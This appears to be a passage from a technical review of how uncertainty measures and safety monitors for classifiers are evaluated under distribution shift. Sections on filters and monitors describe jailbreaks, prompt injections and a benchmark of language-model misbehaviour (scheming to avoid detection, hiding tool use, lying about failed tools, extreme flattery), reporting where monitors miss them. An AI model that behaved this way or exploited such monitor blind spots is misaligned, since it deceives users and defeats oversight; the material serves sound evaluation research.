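The difference $\Delta$ equals the classifier's ordinary margin of confidence multiplied by $p(x)$, the probability of the features $x$. Suppose a classifier predicts 90% against 10% for each of two patients, so the margin is 0.8 for both. One patient has a combination of features found in a tenth of all patients, which gives $\Delta = 0.08$ and a robustness of 0.074. The other has a combination found in one patient in 1,000, which gives a robustness of 0.0008. Both predictions have the same ordinary confidence, but the second is far less robust because its features are so rare under the learned distribution.

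The weakness of the global measure follows from the same formula, under which a doubtful prediction about a common case can score higher than a nearly certain prediction about a rare one.

The local measure perturbs the parts of the classifier separately. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, treats the features as independent within each class, so it stores the probability of each class and the probability of each feature value given the class. The local measure is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which changing each of these probabilities by a share of up to $\varepsilon$ could alter the prediction. It has no closed formula, but a computer can find it quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

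Both papers compare the measures by simulating rejection. They sort the test cases from least to most reliable according to one measure, reject them in that order, and plot an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the accuracy on the remaining cases against the share rejected. (The 2025 paper plots the same information against the share accepted.) If a classifier gets 90% of cases right, a useless measure leaves the curve flat at 90%, and a perfect one brings it to 100% once the least reliable tenth of the cases is rejected. The area under the curve is the accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, which in this example is 0.90 for the useless measure and about 0.995 for the perfect one.

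### Varying size and shift separately

The experiment in *Robustness quantification* uses artificial data, so Detavernier and De Bock could control the amount of data and the shift independently. There are three classes and four features with two to four possible values each. The test population is fixed and the test set has 1,000 cases. The training population is a mixture,

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\gamma)\,P_{\text{test}} + \gamma\,P_{\text{shift}},$$

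where $P_{\text{shift}}$ is a randomly generated distribution and $\gamma$ is 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The training sets have 25, 50 or 100 records. For each of the nine combinations, they drew ten training populations and ten training sets from each, trained a naive Bayes classifier on every set, and averaged the 100 resulting curves.

The runs with no shift ($\gamma = 0$) closely resemble a small-training split. Even in these runs, the five uncertainty measures performed worse as the training set shrank. At a fixed training set size, they performed worse as $\gamma$ increased, especially when the training set was small. The performance of the two robustness measures stayed relatively high and dropped considerably only with 25 records and $\gamma = 0.4$. Their results also varied less between training sets. With 100 records and no shift, they were about as good as the uncertainty measures. The local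 robustness measure was slightly better when data were scarce but unshifted, and the global one was better when data were both scarce and shifted.

This design can separate the effects of training set size and shift because it varies each while holding the other fixed. Scarce data and shift both lower the curves of the uncertainty measures, so a disappointing curve from a single split could be due to either.

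The shift in this experiment is fairly mild. Even at $\gamma = 0.4$, about 60% of the training records come from the test population, so every kind of test case can also appear in training. The result therefore applies to changes in how common each type of input is, and does not extend to types that the training population never produces.

The 2026 study uses 14 real datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection widely used for comparing classifiers. The datasets have 148 to 3,000 records each and cover subjects such as credit applications, heart disease and school results. In the standard setting, the researchers usually trained on 60% of the records. In the harder setting, they trained on 50 records and replaced each feature value in the training data with a wrong one 20% of the time. The table gives results for naive Bayes. The averages across datasets are computed from the published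 areas, and a dataset counts towards every measure that had the largest area on it, including ties.

| Measure | Average area, standard | Average area, harder | Datasets where best, standard | Datasets where best, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the highest class probability | 0.893 | 0.829 | 3 | 0 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.896 | 0.834 | 1 | 4 |
| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0 | 0 |
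| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0 | 1 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 | 6 | 9 |

The local measure was the best on 6 of the 14 datasets in the standard setting and on 9 in the harder one. On average, though, it was a percentage point behind total uncertainty in the standard setting and only about a point ahead in the harder one. On the SPECT heart scans, it trailed total uncertainty by six points in the standard setting and by four in the harder one. The ensemble's epistemic measure was never the best, even in the setting that Detavernier and De Bock designed to increase epistemic uncertainty.

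The standard comparison was repeated using generative forests, which are related to random forests but model the features as well as the class. The local measure was the best on 7 of the 14 datasets, sometimes by a large margin. On one of the two school datasets, its area was 0.962, compared with 0.777 for the highest class probability and 0.938 for the ensemble's epistemic measure.

For most of these datasets, the effects of training-set size and shift can't be separated, because the harder setting changes both at once. The rise from 6 wins to 9 may come from the smaller training set, the corrupted features or both. Detavernier and De Bock show all nine combinations of size and corruption for only one dataset, which covers students' results in Portuguese. On that dataset, the advantage of the robustness measures grew as the training set shrank and, more noticeably, as the corruption increased.

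That dataset is also unusual because it has 29 features. If each value has a 20% chance of corruption, the average training record has nearly six wrong values, compared with fewer than two in a dataset with seven features. The same corruption rate may therefore be a much more severe shift for some datasets than for others.

The researchers also combined the two measures. They ranked the test cases by uncertainty and by robustness, then took a weighted average of each case's two ranks, with weights chosen on the training data. For naive Bayes, the combination often did better than either measure alone. For the forests, the weights were often 0 or 1, so the combined ranking relied on only one measure, sometimes the worse one.

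### How a high error rate flatters a monitor

A safety monitor turns an uncertainty estimate into a decision to accept or reject. Suppose one flags 80% of a classifier's errors and 10% of its correct predictions. The share of its alarms that are justified depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the classifier's error rate, $d$ for the share of errors flagged and $a$ for the share of correct predictions flagged, then

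$$\text{share of justified alarms} = \frac{d\,\varepsilon}{d\,\varepsilon + a\,(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Classifier's error rate | Predictions rejected | Justified alarms | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 77% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 17% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

The monitor is equally good at telling errors from correct predictions in every row. When the classifier's error rate is 30%, a radiologist who reviewed the monitor's alarms would find a mistake in three out of four. At a 1% error rate, the radiologist would find a mistake in one out of 13, and might soon stop checking the alarms carefully.

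A small-training split moves the classifier to a row of this table with a higher error rate. On the photographs of faces, the error rate of Rainforth and Wood's forest rose from 1.6% to 55%, which would raise this monitor's share of justified alarms from 12% to 91%. Reporting only the 91% would badly mislead readers about how the monitor would work with a fully trained classifier.

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. The first is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, or justified alarms. The second is the share of errors that the monitor removed, $(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_w)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $\varepsilon_w$ is the share of all predictions that are wrong and still get through. Unlike the first, the second measure does not depend directly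 on the error rate, so it is safer to carry over from a small-training split, but it does not show how many correct predictions the monitor rejected.

Their monitor, SPROUT, treats the classifier as a black box. It computes up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure, such as the entropy of the prediction, the distance from the training data and the agreement with other classifiers. A second classifier, trained on the errors of many models on other datasets, combines these measures into a decision. Khokhar and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset, so their high error rates come from weak classifiers or hard tasks rather than a small training share.

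The SPROUT monitor's most striking result was on a set of network attacks, where logistic regression, a simple linear method, was wrong 22.63% of the time. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its predictions, including every wrong one. On photographs of food, SPROUT cut one neural network's errors from 16.7% of predictions to 3.3%, but it made little difference on two other image datasets.

Khokhar and colleagues point out that even a perfect monitor has to reject every prediction the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is wrong 23% of the time, a person or a fallback must handle at least 23% of the cases. The near-perfect score may also be partly due to the weakness of logistic regression. SPROUT's most influential measures for this kind of data come from comparisons with other classifiers, including boosted trees, which can model patterns that a linear method misses. If these other classifiers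 are right where the main classifier is wrong, its errors are easy to catch, but it might be better to use one of them instead. The monitor also multiplies the computing time by four or five.

Weak classifiers can inflate even AUC, which doesn't depend directly on the error rate. AUC here is the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticises the common practice of scoring monitors by this measure. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the method's AUC.

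Suppose a fully trained classifier makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, all on difficult inputs, and a monitor detects them with an AUC of 0.75. After training on a tenth of the data, the classifier makes the same ten errors and 90 more on inputs it hasn't learned yet. If the monitor's AUC for these 90 easy errors is 0.95, its overall AUC is 0.93. The monitor now looks excellent, but it is no better at catching the ten errors that remain after full training.

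Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate on the accepted predictions averaged over all thresholds. It is essentially one minus the area that Detavernier and De Bock use. In the example it would get worse, because the 90 extra errors raise it even when the monitor ranks most of them low. The measure combines the accuracy of the classifier with the quality of the monitor, so it suits comparisons between whole systems. It does not isolate the monitor when the training size changes, because even a perfect monitor gets about 0.5% when the classifier's error rate is 10% and about 5% when it is 30%.

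Comparisons between monitors at a single training size are less vulnerable, provided that all the monitors are applied to the same classifier. Detavernier and De Bock's measures meet this condition, so the ranking within each of their settings is fair, even though the general drop from one setting to the other partly reflects a less accurate classifier. To support a claim about a monitor in use, an evaluator should report the share of errors and the share of correct predictions it flags, then recalculate the alarms for the error rate expected in use. Both shares should be measured on a classifier trained on about as much data as the final one.

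Jaeger and colleagues also object that researchers test most monitors either on data from the training population or on entirely new classes, and skip the many shifts in between. Their benchmark covers corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and new classes. The simplest method, which takes the highest class probability as the confidence, performed best overall.

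## Splits that hold out a chosen kind of data

In a specified-shift split, the evaluator chooses which kinds of input are missing from the training set, rather than leaving this to chance as in a small-training split. The evaluator holds out a source, class, period, group or kind of case and trains on the rest, which is usually most of the data. *ControlledShifts*, the driving benchmark, describes such a split with one function that assigns each record a property, such as a danger score, and another that uses the property to send the record to training or testing.

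A held-out type of data stays missing from the training set however many records the set contains, like the side-view X-rays missing from the NIH archive. If performance drops, the evaluator knows how the test cases differed from the training data.

### By source

Filters for language models try to detect requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get the model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other document the model processes). *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets into a collection of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets contained nearly the same kind of data, so Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17. The classifiers were probes on the activations of four language models.

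Leave-one-dataset-out testing is cross-validation in which each fold is a whole dataset. For probes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across the four language models, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC 0.080 to 0.165 higher than leave-one-dataset-out testing.

A shortage of training data can't explain this, because the classifiers that did worse had more of it. Each round of five-fold cross-validation trains on about 84,000 prompts, while 90,000 remain even when the largest dataset is left out.

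The table below compares the Llama probe's accuracy on each of the six datasets that have official test sets. The two columns use partly different prompts from each dataset, so the differences between them are approximate.

| Dataset | Accuracy, other prompts from this dataset in training | Accuracy, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
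| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-playing) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (attempts to override instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Eleven of the 17 datasets in the collection are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can easily learn to label their prompts by recognising the dataset instead of detecting malicious content, much as Zech and colleagues' network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia. A separate classifier identified the source dataset of 96.6% of the collection's prompts.

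To find out how far the probes relied on such shortcuts, Fomin trained them on sparse autoencoder features and compared the weight of each feature with and without each dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature with a retention of 0.9 keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, Llama had shortcuts in 28% of its 50 most heavily weighted features, and Google's Gemma 3 had them in 44%. The cutoff matters a lot, since the Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

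It is less clear that these shortcuts cause the drop. Removing all 14 of them from the Llama probe changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The gap also averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of harmless and malicious prompts, so the single-class datasets are not the whole problem.

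Part of the AUC gap may come from how the AUC was calculated. AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 differently trained classifiers. Pooling lowers the AUC if the classifiers' scores are on different scales, and the best decision threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, which suggests that they were. But the AUC was also as low as 0.655 within single datasets containing both classes, which pooling can't explain.

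A held-out dataset may also closely resemble one in the training set. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so holding out one leaves similar prompts from the other in training. When Fomin held out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks, holding out the whole category made almost no further difference (70.8% against 69.8%). Holding out one dataset therefore shows how a filter might handle a new source of prompts, but it can be too easy a test for new kinds of attack.

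### By content

The MOOD benchmark by Feng and colleagues holds out kinds of misbehaviour to test monitors that read conversations with a language model and flag unsafe behaviour by the model. Companies have trained the available monitors on very large safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, and companies would probably train the next version on any that was found. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on 85,164 conversations chosen to exclude seven known kinds of failure, then tested them on those failures.

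This limits the kinds of conversations in the training data rather than the number. One of the seven test sets has 1,458 conversations in which the model lies about tools, for example by claiming that a failed function call succeeded. If the evaluator mixed these into the training pool and trained on a random 1% of it, the sample of 866 conversations would contain about 15 of them, and the chance of its containing none would be less than one in a million. A random sample small enough to reliably exclude this failure would be too small for the monitor to learn much about anything else. MOOD's training set, by contrast, has tens of thousands of ordinary safe and unsafe conversations and none of these lies.

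Feng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the training data for each held-out failure. It usually flagged under 1% of the conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. The general text on which the underlying language models were first trained probably described many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from later training.

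They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, and measured recall (also called sensitivity). The table shows results for a monitor built on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, alone and combined with two detectors of unfamiliar input. One detector measures how unlikely the text is under a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far the monitor's activations are from their usual values on safe conversations.

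| Unsafe behaviour in the test set | Conversations | Recall, monitor alone | Recall, with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding its use of tools | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
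| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Average recall on the seven new failures was 31.3% for the monitor alone and 39.2% with the detectors. The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the familiar failures in the first row. Some of the drop from 90.8% may have occurred because the new failures are harder to detect, rather than because they are new. Insecure code, for example, could be hard to spot even for a monitor trained on it.

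A plausible explanation for the near-zero results on tools is that the monitor learned to treat all function calls as safe, because those in the training data always succeed and are always labeled "safe". An ensemble of five monitors did no better than one because their outputs were highly correlated. Their agreement was not evidence that they were right, just as it would not be for two networks that had never seen a side-view X-ray.

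Detectors of unfamiliar input can also flag harmless conversations, and MOOD measures this too. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The monitor alone flagged none of them, but with the activation-based detector added, it flagged 98.4%. Training that detector on just 20 Swahili conversations cut the figure to 7.6% without reducing recall on the unsafe test sets. So these false alarms may be easy to fix once somebody has noticed them.

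Greater variety in the training data helped with some failures. For each held-out failure, Feng and colleagues trained one monitor on the original data plus the other six failures. They compared it with six monitors, each trained on one of the six, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Both arrangements benefit when two failures resemble each other, so if the single monitor does better, that suggests variety itself was useful. The single monitor did clearly better on hidden tool use and scheming, but there was little difference on most of the others.

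### By class

Holding out whole classes of attack or fault is an older way to create unfamiliar inputs. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) used it to test classifiers that can withhold a prediction. The three datasets contained sensor or system records on network attacks, computer errors and failures of a control system. The classifiers only had to tell normal operation from an attack, error or failure. Half of each dataset was used for training and 30% for testing, but some types of problem appeared only in the test set, including brute-force password attacks, errors in three software services, and oil leaks. These new types made up 20% of the test set for network attacks, 12% for the control system and 8% for computer errors.

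On the control system, a random forest was wrong 12.57% of the time, about the rate expected if it missed nearly every oil leak and made few other mistakes. Its wrong predictions also had high confidence, so rejecting every prediction with a confidence below 80% removed only 0.05% of the predictions and left the error rate unchanged.

On network attacks, the forest misclassified 12.33% of the test records, and 20% of the test records were attacks of new types. Even if every error was a missed attack of a new type, the forest still detected at least 38% of those attacks. A classifier can therefore detect some attacks of a new type, because they resemble attacks in the training set.

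On the control system, a decision tree that checked whether each input was of a known kind rejected 12.53% of the predictions, nearly all of them wrong, and left an error rate of 0.12%. But such a tree has to be trained on both known and unknown inputs, and Zoppi and colleagues do not explain where the unknown ones came from. If they were oil leaks, the tree had been trained on the fault held out from the forest, so the fault was not new to the system as a whole.

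Zoppi and colleagues didn't train a version with the removed types left in, so their results can't be compared with those from a random split. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) includes that comparison for prompt injections. The detector's accuracy was 100.0% on a random tenth of the training pool and averaged 75.5% when the researchers withheld three types of attack. New attack types probably account for only part of that gap. The prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the random test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, so the perfect score came partly from recognising near-copies.

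### By difficulty

Records of ordinary driving contain few dangerous moments, and two studies put as many of these moments as possible into the test set. The programs in both studies predict the paths of road users and are not classifiers, but the same split would work equally well for a classifier.

*SafeShift* (2023) used about 170,000 recorded scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Near misses are easy to overlook in such recordings because somebody usually brakes in time. The researchers therefore scored each scene for danger twice, once as it happened and once as if a road user had kept going at the same speed, as a distracted driver might. They ranked the scenes by the higher of the two scores and used the top 20% as the test set.

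The main measure was the collision rate, the average number of times a predicted path runs into another road user's recorded path. One predictor's rate rose 127%, from 0.044 on ordinary scenes to 0.100 on the held-out ones, and another's rose 136%. Under a random split, neither rate changed by more than 2%.

It is tempting to conclude that the predictors failed because they had never trained on dangerous scenes. But the test scenes are also harder in themselves. Even in the recordings, the collision rate was 0.005 on the ordinary scenes and 0.017 on the held-out ones. A rough calculation suggests that difficulty explains most of the increase. Weighting the first predictor's two results by the share of scenes gives an overall rate of

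$$0.8 \times 0.044 + 0.2 \times 0.100 = 0.055.$$

The same predictor had a rate of 0.061 when it was trained and tested on a random mixture of all scenes. If leaving dangerous scenes out of training had done much harm, the first number should be higher than the second. The calculation is approximate because the published rates average over cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Testing a predictor from the random split on the same dangerous scenes would settle whether leaving them out did much harm.

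*ControlledShifts* (2026) divided about 45,000 Waymo scenes in several ways, always with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. With a random split, performance changed by less than 1% on average between validation and test scenes. When the test set held the scenes most dangerous to the self-driving car, the collision rate rose by about 26%.

Another of its splits better separates unfamiliar scenes from hard ones. It holds out groups of scenes with unusual road layouts, which turned out to be mostly simple, straight roads. A basic predictor that ignored the map and all other road users did slightly better on these scenes, and the average collision rate fell by 5%. Yet the four full predictors' errors in predicting road users' final positions were 8% to 37% larger than on familiar layouts. The held-out roads were apparently no harder, so unfamiliarity more likely explains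 the larger errors.

The size of the drop in performance can be a poor guide to which predictor is safest. On the dangerous scenes, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45%, the largest percentage increase of any predictor, but only to 0.032. The other three full predictors had rates between 0.066 and 0.078.

### By feature range

A simple option for tables of numbers is to keep extreme values out of training. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, did this to test a cheap kind of ensemble whose networks share most of their weights. They picked the two most influential numerical features in each dataset and moved every record in the top or bottom 2.5% of either one to the test set. If the features are independent, the share of records this affects is

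$$1 - (1 - 2 \times 0.025)^2 = 9.75\%.$$

They then added enough randomly chosen ordinary records to bring the test set to about 20% of the data. The training set was therefore about as large as in their standard 80/20 split, and roughly half the test records were extreme.

On California housing data, a regression task, the typical error of both the low-compute ensemble and an ordinary one rose from about 0.097 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single network's rose from about 0.1 to 0.54. Half the test records are ordinary, so these figures understate the effect. If the error on the ordinary records stayed the same, the ensembles' error on the extreme records was about 0.24.

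The same procedure had little effect on other datasets. Errors hardly changed on a diabetes dataset, although its test set has only about 90 people, too few to reveal a modest effect. Blørstad and colleagues also describe predictive performance on the three classification datasets as unchanged. The low-compute ensemble's epistemic uncertainty nearly tripled on a dataset of speech sounds, from 0.009 to 0.026, but barely changed on the income and breast cancer datasets.

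On those two datasets, all four methods had lower total uncertainty on the shifted test set. Extreme values can make a case easier to classify, for instance if an unusually large tumour measurement points clearly to cancer. An evaluator who holds out the tails of a feature should therefore check that this makes the task harder before taking a good result as evidence of robustness.

### What each split imitates

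The studies differ in how much data they hold out and in the change they stand for.

| Study | Held out | Training set | Test set | Result against a random split or familiar data | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | One dataset | 90,000 to 104,600 prompts | 400 to 15,000 prompts | AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points lower | Prompts from a new source |
| Feng and colleagues | Seven kinds of failure | 85,164 conversations | 583 to 2,203 per failure | Recall 31.3% instead of 90.8% | A failure that developers did not foresee |
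| Zoppi and colleagues | Types of attack or fault | Half of each dataset, less the removed types | 30% of each dataset | Not measured | A new attack or fault |
| *SafeShift* | Riskiest 20% of scenes | About 135,000 scenes, including validation | About 35,000 scenes | Collision rate up 127% and 136%, against 2% or less | More dangerous traffic |
| *ControlledShifts*, safety split | Riskiest 15% of scenes | About 31,500 scenes | About 6,750 scenes | Collision rate up 26%, against almost no change | More dangerous traffic |
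| Blørstad and colleagues | Extreme values of two features | About 80% of 442 to 48,842 records | About 20% | Error up from 0.097 to 0.18 on housing, little change elsewhere | Inputs outside the usual range |

None of these training sets is small relative to its dataset, and each test measures the effect of a change that somebody could describe to an engineer or a regulator. Finding that a monitor misses lies about failed tools is also more useful than finding that it does worse with a tenth of the data, because it helps the developers decide what to collect next.

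### Guessing the shift

The main weakness is that the designer has to guess which change will matter. *SafeShift* also tried an existing method that holds out groups of scenes by features such as the shape of the road. On the same data, the same two predictors had collision rates 15% and 21% lower on the held-out scenes than on the familiar ones. An evaluator who had tried only that split could have concluded that the predictors were safe in unfamiliar traffic. *ControlledShifts* acknowledges that its three splits don't cover every change a self-driving car may meet.

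Designers also cannot hold out a kind of data they don't know about. The failures in MOOD are new to its monitors, but people chose them, and a failure that nobody has thought of may be easier or harder to catch. Security classifiers also face attackers who respond to the defence. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap between the two kinds of test may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

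### Differences in labelling

When the held-out data come from another source, their labels may follow different rules. In Fomin's collection, the examples labelled malicious include requests for dangerous information in some datasets, instructions hidden in an email in others, and, in Mosscap, any attempt to get a chatbot to reveal its password. A classifier trained without Mosscap has little basis for treating a polite question about a password as an attack. Some of its errors on Mosscap may therefore reflect a different definition of "malicious" rather than a failure to recognise something dangerous.

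Medical data have the same problem when hospitals diagnose or code a disease differently. Evaluators can limit it by having the same people relabel a sample from each source. Splits within a single dataset, such as those by difficulty or feature range, mostly avoid it because all the labels follow one set of rules.

### Too few sources

A test on held-out sources can be imprecise even with thousands of records, because accuracy varies from source to source. The Llama probe's accuracy on Fomin's 17 held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with an average of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If the datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the standard error of that average would be $16.4/\sqrt{17}$, or about 4 points. With only three sources and the same spread, it would be more than 9 points.

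The published 95% interval for the probe's pooled AUC is far narrower, from 0.911 to 0.915. It counts all 105,000 prompts as independent, so it shows how precisely Fomin measured performance on these datasets but gives almost no information about how the probe would perform on a new one. Results from one language model also don't predict results from another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset when it was held out, while the probe on the smallest model, the two-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, caught none.

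Having few sources also biases the estimate. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) points out that leaving out one of $n$ sources tests a classifier trained on only $n-1$ of them. The final classifier will train on all $n$ and will probably do better at a new hospital, especially if $n$ is small. With three hospitals, each round leaves a third of them out of training, compared with a twentieth when there are 20. Ordinary cross-validation instead overestimates performance at a new hospital, because every hospital appears in both the training and test data.

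## Does the test measure only a shortage of data?

Holding out a hospital or a type of attack means testing the classifier on a different population from the one it was trained on. Training on a small random share changes only the amount of data. A critic can therefore object that a small-training split measures how much performance drops when data is scarce, and that this is no guide to the drop under a distribution shift.

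### The objection as an equation

Let $f_n$ be a classifier trained on $n$ records from the population $P$, and let $f$ be the classifier that the same method would produce with unlimited records from $P$. As before, $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are error rates on $P$ and on $Q$, the population in which the classifier will work. The gap between the small-data classifier's error in use and the large-data classifier's error at home is

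$$R_Q(f_n) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{[R_Q(f_n) - R_Q(f)]}_{\text{scarcity}} + \underbrace{[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]}_{\text{shift}}.$$

The scarcity term is the extra error from having only $n$ records, and the shift term is the extra error that would remain with unlimited records from $P$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats shift as an addition to the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample. It adds that low error on the training population does not guarantee low error on another population unless the two are related in some known way.

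In a small-training split, $Q$ is $P$, so the shift term is $R_P(f) - R_P(f) = 0$. Only the scarcity term remains, $R_P(f_n) - R_P(f)$, which is the height of the learning curve above its floor. The objection is therefore arithmetically correct. A defender of the test can accept it and still argue that the scarcity term is worth knowing, or that it is a good enough guide to the shift term.

### Systems that really are short of data

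Some safety systems really will be short of data, like the detector for a factory with only five recorded faults. For these systems, the scarcity term is worth measuring in its own right.

A system trained on little data may also face a distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) mentions a tool for assessing criminal risk. Its developers trained it on several hundred defendants in Ohio, and courts eventually used it throughout the United States. Training such a tool on several hundred cases from a larger set of Ohio records, then testing it on the rest, could have shown how well it would work for other defendants in Ohio, but not how it would do in Texas.

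Distribution shifts also harm systems trained on plenty of data. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with real distribution shifts. One of them has 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals, some showing breast cancer. A standard network was right on 93.2% of new images from the hospitals it trained on, but on only 70.3% of images from a hospital it had never seen. The dataset has many images from few hospitals, and drawing fewer images at random does not imitate a shortage of hospitals.

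### Unfamiliar inputs, whatever the cause

A missed pneumonia is just as harmful if more training data would have prevented the error, so one could argue that an evaluator should care about unfamiliar inputs regardless of why they are unfamiliar. Friedman and Chowers start from a similar idea, that any finite dataset covers only part of the population it was drawn from. In their experiments with generated images, across several types of shift, accuracy also fell roughly in proportion to the average distance between a shifted image and the nearest training image.

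But their results on training-set size support the critic. The drop persisted when they doubled the training set, but disappeared when they trained on images from the generator's whole space. They conclude that the range of the training data matters for robustness, not just the number of images. The smaller of their two training sets already had 50,000 images, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real shortage would add.

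The cause also affects which inputs are unfamiliar. A small random sample mostly misses rare types; even 100 records will almost always include a type that makes up 5% of the population. But at a new hospital, the unfamiliar type may be the most common one, for instance if every film comes from a scanner the old hospital did not have. A small-training split can show how a classifier handles rare types missing from its training, but hardly ever how it handles a common type that is missing.

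### Familiar accuracy as a guide to shifted accuracy

Classifiers that do better on familiar data often do better on shifted data too. If this relation were reliable, an evaluator could estimate how well a classifier handles shifted data without testing it on any.

To test the relation, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of these models and of versions saved partway through training. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), includes this work and gives the scale as more than 100,000 models and 60 distribution shifts, apparently counting the saved versions as models.

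They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar test data against its accuracy on shifted data, after applying the probit transform to both. This transform converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. For example, when the familiar data was CIFAR-10 and the shifted data was CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes, a line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models.

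Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which amounts to a small-training split with a second, shifted test set. The models trained on less data were less accurate on both test sets, but they stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. The researchers found the same for four other shifts, including one to satellite images taken in later years.

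They offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose two classes are equally common, the average features of one class are $\mu$ and those of the other are $-\mu$, and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every feature. A classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to a direction $\theta$ of length 1 is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift multiply the difference between the classes by $\alpha$, multiply the noise by $\gamma$, and move the class averages by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The accuracy becomes

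$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta\right).$$

When there are very many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta$, so the last part is close to zero. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}),$$

a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. More training data improves $\theta$ and moves the classifier up the line, but the slope depends only on the shift.

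This is why the error in a small-training split does not measure how much error a shift causes. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on familiar data after full training and 80% of the time after training on a tenth of the data. The table applies the formula to these figures with three slopes. Miller and colleagues used 0.7 in a simulation, and the other two are for comparison.

| Slope | Full training, after the shift | Trained on a tenth, after the shift | Cost of the shift with full training |
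|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 0 points |
| 0.7 | 87.5% | 72.2% | 7.5 points |
| 0.4 | 74.5% | 63.2% | 20.5 points |

The small-training split shows a loss of 15 points in every row, so the evaluator needs labelled data from the shifted population to find out which row applies.

The line does support using familiar data to rank models. Because it slopes upwards, the model with higher accuracy on familiar data also has higher accuracy on shifted data, however steep the line is. Miller reports that question-answering systems often kept the same order on new kinds of text even though their scores fell considerably.

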